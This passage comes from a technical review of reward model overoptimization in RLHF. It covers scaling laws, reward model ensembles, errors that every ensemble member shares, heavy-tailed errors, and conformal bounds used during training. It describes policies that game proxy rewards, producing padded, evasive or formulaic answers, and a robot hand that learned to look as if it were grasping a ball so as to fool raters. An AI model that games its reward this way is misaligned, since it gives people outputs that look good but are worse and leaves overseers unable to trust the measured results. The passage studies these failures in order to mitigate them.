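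$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted separately for each method. The best-of-$n$ curve peaks at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$, and the gain returns to zero at twice that distance. With $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.2$, the peak is at $d=2.5$, equivalent to choosing the best of about 1,400 answers. Gao and colleagues fitted the curve to samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

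Larger proxy models and more data reduced overoptimization, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger policy didn't overoptimize more. A penalty on the KL divergence had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this may depend on the settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) examines how the allowed divergence should depend on the number of comparisons.

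The fall in gold reward also helps identify the cause. If the proxy differed from the gold reward only by independent normal noise, the shrinkage formula would apply, and a higher proxy reward would always mean a higher gold reward on average, even if the gain was smaller than the proxy predicted. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to extremal errors, though noise with a different distribution could also produce it. Their study measured reward rather than coverage, so it shows that optimization went too far but not how often a stated bound would have failed.

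Overoptimization can occur without a separate reward model. Direct alignment methods train the policy on preference data in a single step, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the curve that fits reinforcement learning also fits their win rates, as judged by GPT-4. Correcting for answer length, an obvious feature to exploit, didn't stop win rates from declining and may have made the decline worse.

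### Ensembles of reward models

An ensemble is a group of models trained for the same task with some variation, such as different random starting points. The hope is that their errors differ, so disagreement reveals where they are unreliable. Coste and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining the predictions. In terms of cost, they are:

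- the average prediction
- the highest predicted cost
- the average plus a multiple of the variance among the predictions

The average of the models' predicted costs isn't conservative, because one model that greatly underestimates the cost can make a bad answer look good. The highest predicted cost is safe as long as at least one model doesn't underestimate the true cost.

The three rules are closely related. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) derives a single adjusted reward that depends on how cautious the operator is. For costs, its cautious version is

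$$\tilde c=\beta\log\mathbb E_p\big[e^{c/\beta}\big],$$

where $p$ describes the operator's uncertainty about the cost, and a smaller $\beta$ means more caution. If two equally credible models predict costs of 2 and 4, the adjusted cost is 3.05 for $\beta=10$, 3.43 for $\beta=1$ and 3.93 for $\beta=0.1$. It moves from the average toward the worst case. If $p$ is normal, the adjusted cost is exactly the mean plus the variance divided by $2\beta$. But if both models predict 2, the adjusted cost is 2 for every $\beta$, even if the true cost is 10.

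Coste and colleagues tested the rules in an extended version of Gao and colleagues' setup, with and without wrong labels for 25% of the comparisons. The two conservative rules improved best-of-$n$ performance by up to 70% and practically eliminated overoptimization. In reinforcement learning, they always reduced overoptimization, and adding a small KL penalty prevented it without reducing performance. These results are strong, but they measure reward, not coverage, and the judge was again a reward model. If the judge shares an error with the whole ensemble, exploiting that error raises the measured performance.

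Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less favorable conclusion with human preference data. Their three tasks were summarizing Reddit posts, giving helpful replies in a dialogue, and writing summaries that are faithful to their source. For each task and each of three model sizes, they trained 25 reward models by fine-tuning five pretrained models, which differed only in their random seed, five times each.

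On ordinary test data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate. For Reddit summaries, the largest models averaged 71.4% accuracy, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. But when two models with different pretraining each chose the best of 16 answers, they disagreed more than half the time on the Reddit and dialogue tasks. Reinforcement learning increased the disagreement, especially when it let the policy move further from the original.

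Eisenstein and colleagues then combined five models in each ensemble. Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining and ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning both did better than single models when scored with a larger reward model and a separate language model. The ensembles with different pretraining did better of the two. Models that share pretraining also share errors, and they tended to overrate answers selected using one of them. Unlike Gao and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that a KL penalty and a better reward model complement each other.

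Even the more varied ensembles didn't prevent all exploitation. Summaries became too short when the policy optimized for factual accuracy and too wordy when it optimized for quality, and dialogue answers became formulaic. All the models in an ensemble rewarded these patterns. Like the two earlier studies, this one measured reward and preference, not coverage.

Training several full language models takes a lot of memory and computation, which pushes operators toward less varied ensembles. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) therefore presents a measure of uncertainty that needs less of both. *UMM-RM* (2025) reviews other ways to save resources, such as giving one shared network several output layers or training a small add-on for each member. Eisenstein and colleagues note that the add-on method, and another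 that averages the models' weights, vary only the fine-tuning. These methods can catch errors that arise during fine-tuning, but every member inherits the errors of the shared network.

### Models that agree and are wrong together

An ensemble's disagreement measures only the errors that differ between its members. Suppose five models score three answers to a question, and the policy adds two standard deviations to the average predicted cost:

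| Answer | Average prediction | Standard deviation | Penalized score | True cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short and correct | 3.0 | 0.2 | 3.4 | 3 |
| Off-topic | 2.0 | 1.5 | 5.0 | 6 |
| Long and evasive | 2.5 | 0.1 | 2.7 | 6 |

The penalty makes the policy switch from the off-topic answer to the long, evasive one, which is just as bad. It removes the error on which the models' scores differ, but not the error they share. Eisenstein and colleagues show real examples of both errors, an off-topic reply that only some models scored highly and a wordy, unhelpful one that all of them scored highly.

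An example with normally distributed errors shows how much damage shared errors can do. Suppose every action has an expected cost of 0, and each model's error for an action is the sum of two independent normal parts, each with variance 1/2. All the models share one part, and the other is specific to each model. Both parts are independent across actions.

With an unlimited number of models, the specific parts average out, so only the common part remains as error in the average. The standard deviation among the models is 0.71 for every action. Adding 1.28 standard deviations to the average gives an upper bound on the expected cost. This bound holds for 90% of actions chosen at random, so it looks well calibrated.

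The policy takes the action with the lowest bound, and that bound holds only if none of the shared errors is too low. The probability of this is $0.9^{10}$, or 35%, with ten actions and about 1 in 38,000 with a hundred. The average underestimate is 1.09 with ten actions and 1.77 with a hundred, compared with 1.54 and 2.51 for a single model. Adding more models of the same kind to the ensemble would not reduce it further.

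In the worked example with ten actions, an error shared by all the actions in a context reduced the winner's curse because it canceled out of the comparison. But an error that all the models in an ensemble share about one action doesn't cancel. It makes that action look better than the others without increasing the spread of the models' predictions.

Dynamics models have the same weakness. If a robot's training data contain no wet floors, several models trained on them may all predict that its brakes work normally on a wet floor, and a policy trained on their simulations learns to drive too fast there. The policy also chooses which states to visit, so it can return to a shared error many times. Penalties still help when the models disagree about unfamiliar states. Jin and colleagues cite two methods from 2020, by Yu and co-workers and by Kidambi and co-workers, that combine learned dynamics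 models with pessimism and succeed in experiments. The inequality requires the penalty to bound the error everywhere, and those experiments do not show that it does.

### Rare but very large errors

The normal distribution makes very large errors extremely unlikely. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) studies what happens when they are more common, treating the measure as the goal plus an error. Goodhart's law is weak when the errors are normal. But if the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the measure and the goal are negatively correlated among the top values of the measure.

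A few large errors are enough to produce a similar effect. Suppose the true savings from different actions have a standard normal distribution, and so do 99% of the prediction errors. The other 1% of errors are also normal, but with a standard deviation of 10. The text's calculation gives these averages:

| Predicted saving | Average true saving |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1.9 |
| 6 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 0.1 |

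Up to a predicted saving of about 4, the action with the better prediction is usually the better action, and the actual saving is about half the predicted one. Above that, large errors become the main source of high predictions. A predicted saving of 6 is about ten times as likely to come from a large error as from a good action with an ordinary error. A policy that chooses among a few actions therefore benefits from the model, while one that searches millions ends up with an action little better than average.

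In the earlier case, some actions really did have extreme costs, so it was right to shrink extreme predictions less. Here the extreme values come from prediction errors, so the most extreme predictions need the most shrinkage. An uncertainty penalty can provide this if the models disagree strongly wherever the error is large, but if all the models share the large errors, the penalty stays small and the policy still selects the affected actions.

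Ordinary conformal calibration does little to reveal the large errors in this example. They affect just 1% of the calibration cases, so they would widen a 90% margin only slightly. The bound would have nearly correct coverage for random actions but would fail for most actions with a predicted saving of 10.

### Conformal bounds inside training

Two methods from 2026 use conformal prediction while training the policy, instead of applying it to the finished policy. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a popular training method that generates several answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides the difference by the group's standard deviation. The policy then learns to give answers with positive results more often and those with negative results less often.

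In one illustration, a good short answer gets a reward of 8 and a padded one that ignores the instructions gets 20. The group average is 9, so the good answer's normalized reward is −0.15 and the padded one's is 1.66. The policy learns to write padded answers because of a single wrong reward.

Their reward model predicts a range of possible rewards for each answer, and conformal calibration sets the width of that range. The method treats the width as a measure of noise and multiplies each answer's influence on training by

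$$\frac{\text{variance of true rewards}}{\text{variance of true rewards}+\text{noise variance}}.$$

This is the shrinkage factor from the worked example. It reduces the influence of uncertain answers whether they look good or bad, so the method isn't pessimistic in the sense of the inequality. The formula also divides the full width of the range by the normal quantile when it should divide half the width, which doubles the estimated standard deviation of the noise. If the actual noise variance equals the variance of true rewards, an answer should get a factor of 0.5 but gets at most 0.2.

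Pan and colleagues say in their abstract that the method reduces exploitation of the reward model and improves the resulting policy, but the experiments in the paper test only reward prediction. On the half of the test cases with the least estimated uncertainty, the model explained 54.3%, 79.4% and 98.5% of the variation in rewards across three preference data sets, compared with 52.7%, 77.0% and 95.5% for the best competing methods. These figures measure neither coverage nor the quality of a trained policy. Pan and colleagues list broader tests of policy training as future work and acknowledge that the calibration may become unreliable if training changes the answers a lot.

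Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *LatentCP-DPO*, put conformal sets into the training objective itself. They extend direct preference optimization (DPO), one of the methods that need no separate reward model. Their procedure has four steps:

1. Train a first policy on some of the human comparisons.
2. Use other comparisons to calibrate conformal sets for which answer, or which ranking of several answers, people prefer.
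3. Find all the reward differences that would give the outcomes in each set a high enough probability.
4. Train the final policy to do as well as possible under the least favorable of these reward differences.

The third step turns a guarantee about observed preferences into one about hidden rewards. Suppose the conformal sets miss the preferred outcome at most 5% of the time. By Markov's inequality, the miss probability under the true rewards exceeds 25% in at most one fifth of cases, because otherwise the average would exceed 5%. The method therefore keeps every reward difference that gives a miss probability of at most 25%, and the resulting set contains the true difference with probability at least 80%.

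When a conformal set contains only one of two answers, the other still has a 25% chance of being preferred in the worst case. Training therefore doesn't push the final policy's certainty about the preference above 75%, whereas ordinary DPO would push it toward 100%. If the set contains both answers, the best policy for that pair treats them as equally good.

The guarantee is marginal and covers questions and candidate answers from a fixed distribution, not the answers that the final policy learns to write. A separate theorem bounds how much worse the final policy can be than the best one. The bound includes a factor for how well the comparison data control reward errors on the policies' own answers, and this factor can be very large when those answers differ from the ones in the data. The guarantee also assumes a correct model of how rewards produce preferences.

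Liu and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the conformal sets cause a bias that doesn't disappear as the number of unlabeled training cases grows. In their simulations with known rewards, the policy's loss likewise falls with more data but levels off above zero. When they removed the conformal restriction and guarded against every possible distribution of rankings, the loss leveled off at a higher value, so the conformal sets provided useful information.

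The main test with a language model used Qwen3-8B and questions with six ranked answers each, giving 720 possible rankings. At the same target coverage, the new method's prediction sets for the rankings were 2.78% smaller on average than those of ordinary DPO. Its policy identified the preferred answer in a pair 66.6% of the time, compared with 66.5% for ordinary DPO. The test measured coverage on answers from the data set, whereas a test of the winner's curse would measure it on answers the policy writes after training against the bounds. Extending the method to a policy that collects new preferences during training remains future work.

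These results improve uncertainty estimates on familiar data, and the second method's sets come with a clearly stated guarantee. The basic difficulty remains, because the calibration cases still don't come from the policy that training produces.

### New labels for the policy's own outputs

Fresh human ratings of the policy's latest outputs address the problem more directly. They can reveal an error that every model in the ensemble shares, and they provide the chosen-action outcomes that conformal calibration needs. Gao and colleagues estimate the benefit of retraining the reward model on new ratings from time to time. Suppose training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal stages, with a new reward model for each, and the same curve applies every time. The gold reward is then

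$$k\cdot\frac dk\Big(\alpha-\beta\log\frac dk\Big)=d\,(\alpha-\beta\log d+\beta\log k).$$

Four stages add $\beta d\log 4$, or about $1.4\beta d$, to the reward from a single stage. The gain comes from the part of the curve that Gao and colleagues associate with extremal errors. The regressional loss remains because each new reward model has its own noise. Gao and colleagues derived this formula from their other results but didn't test it, and they expect it to stop holding if the stages are too short.

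New ratings can't correct errors that the raters share with the reward model. Gao and colleagues mention a robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. If the raters judge from the same misleading camera angle, their new ratings will be as wrong as the old ones, and a cost bound calibrated on the new ratings will apply only to how bad the grasp looks.
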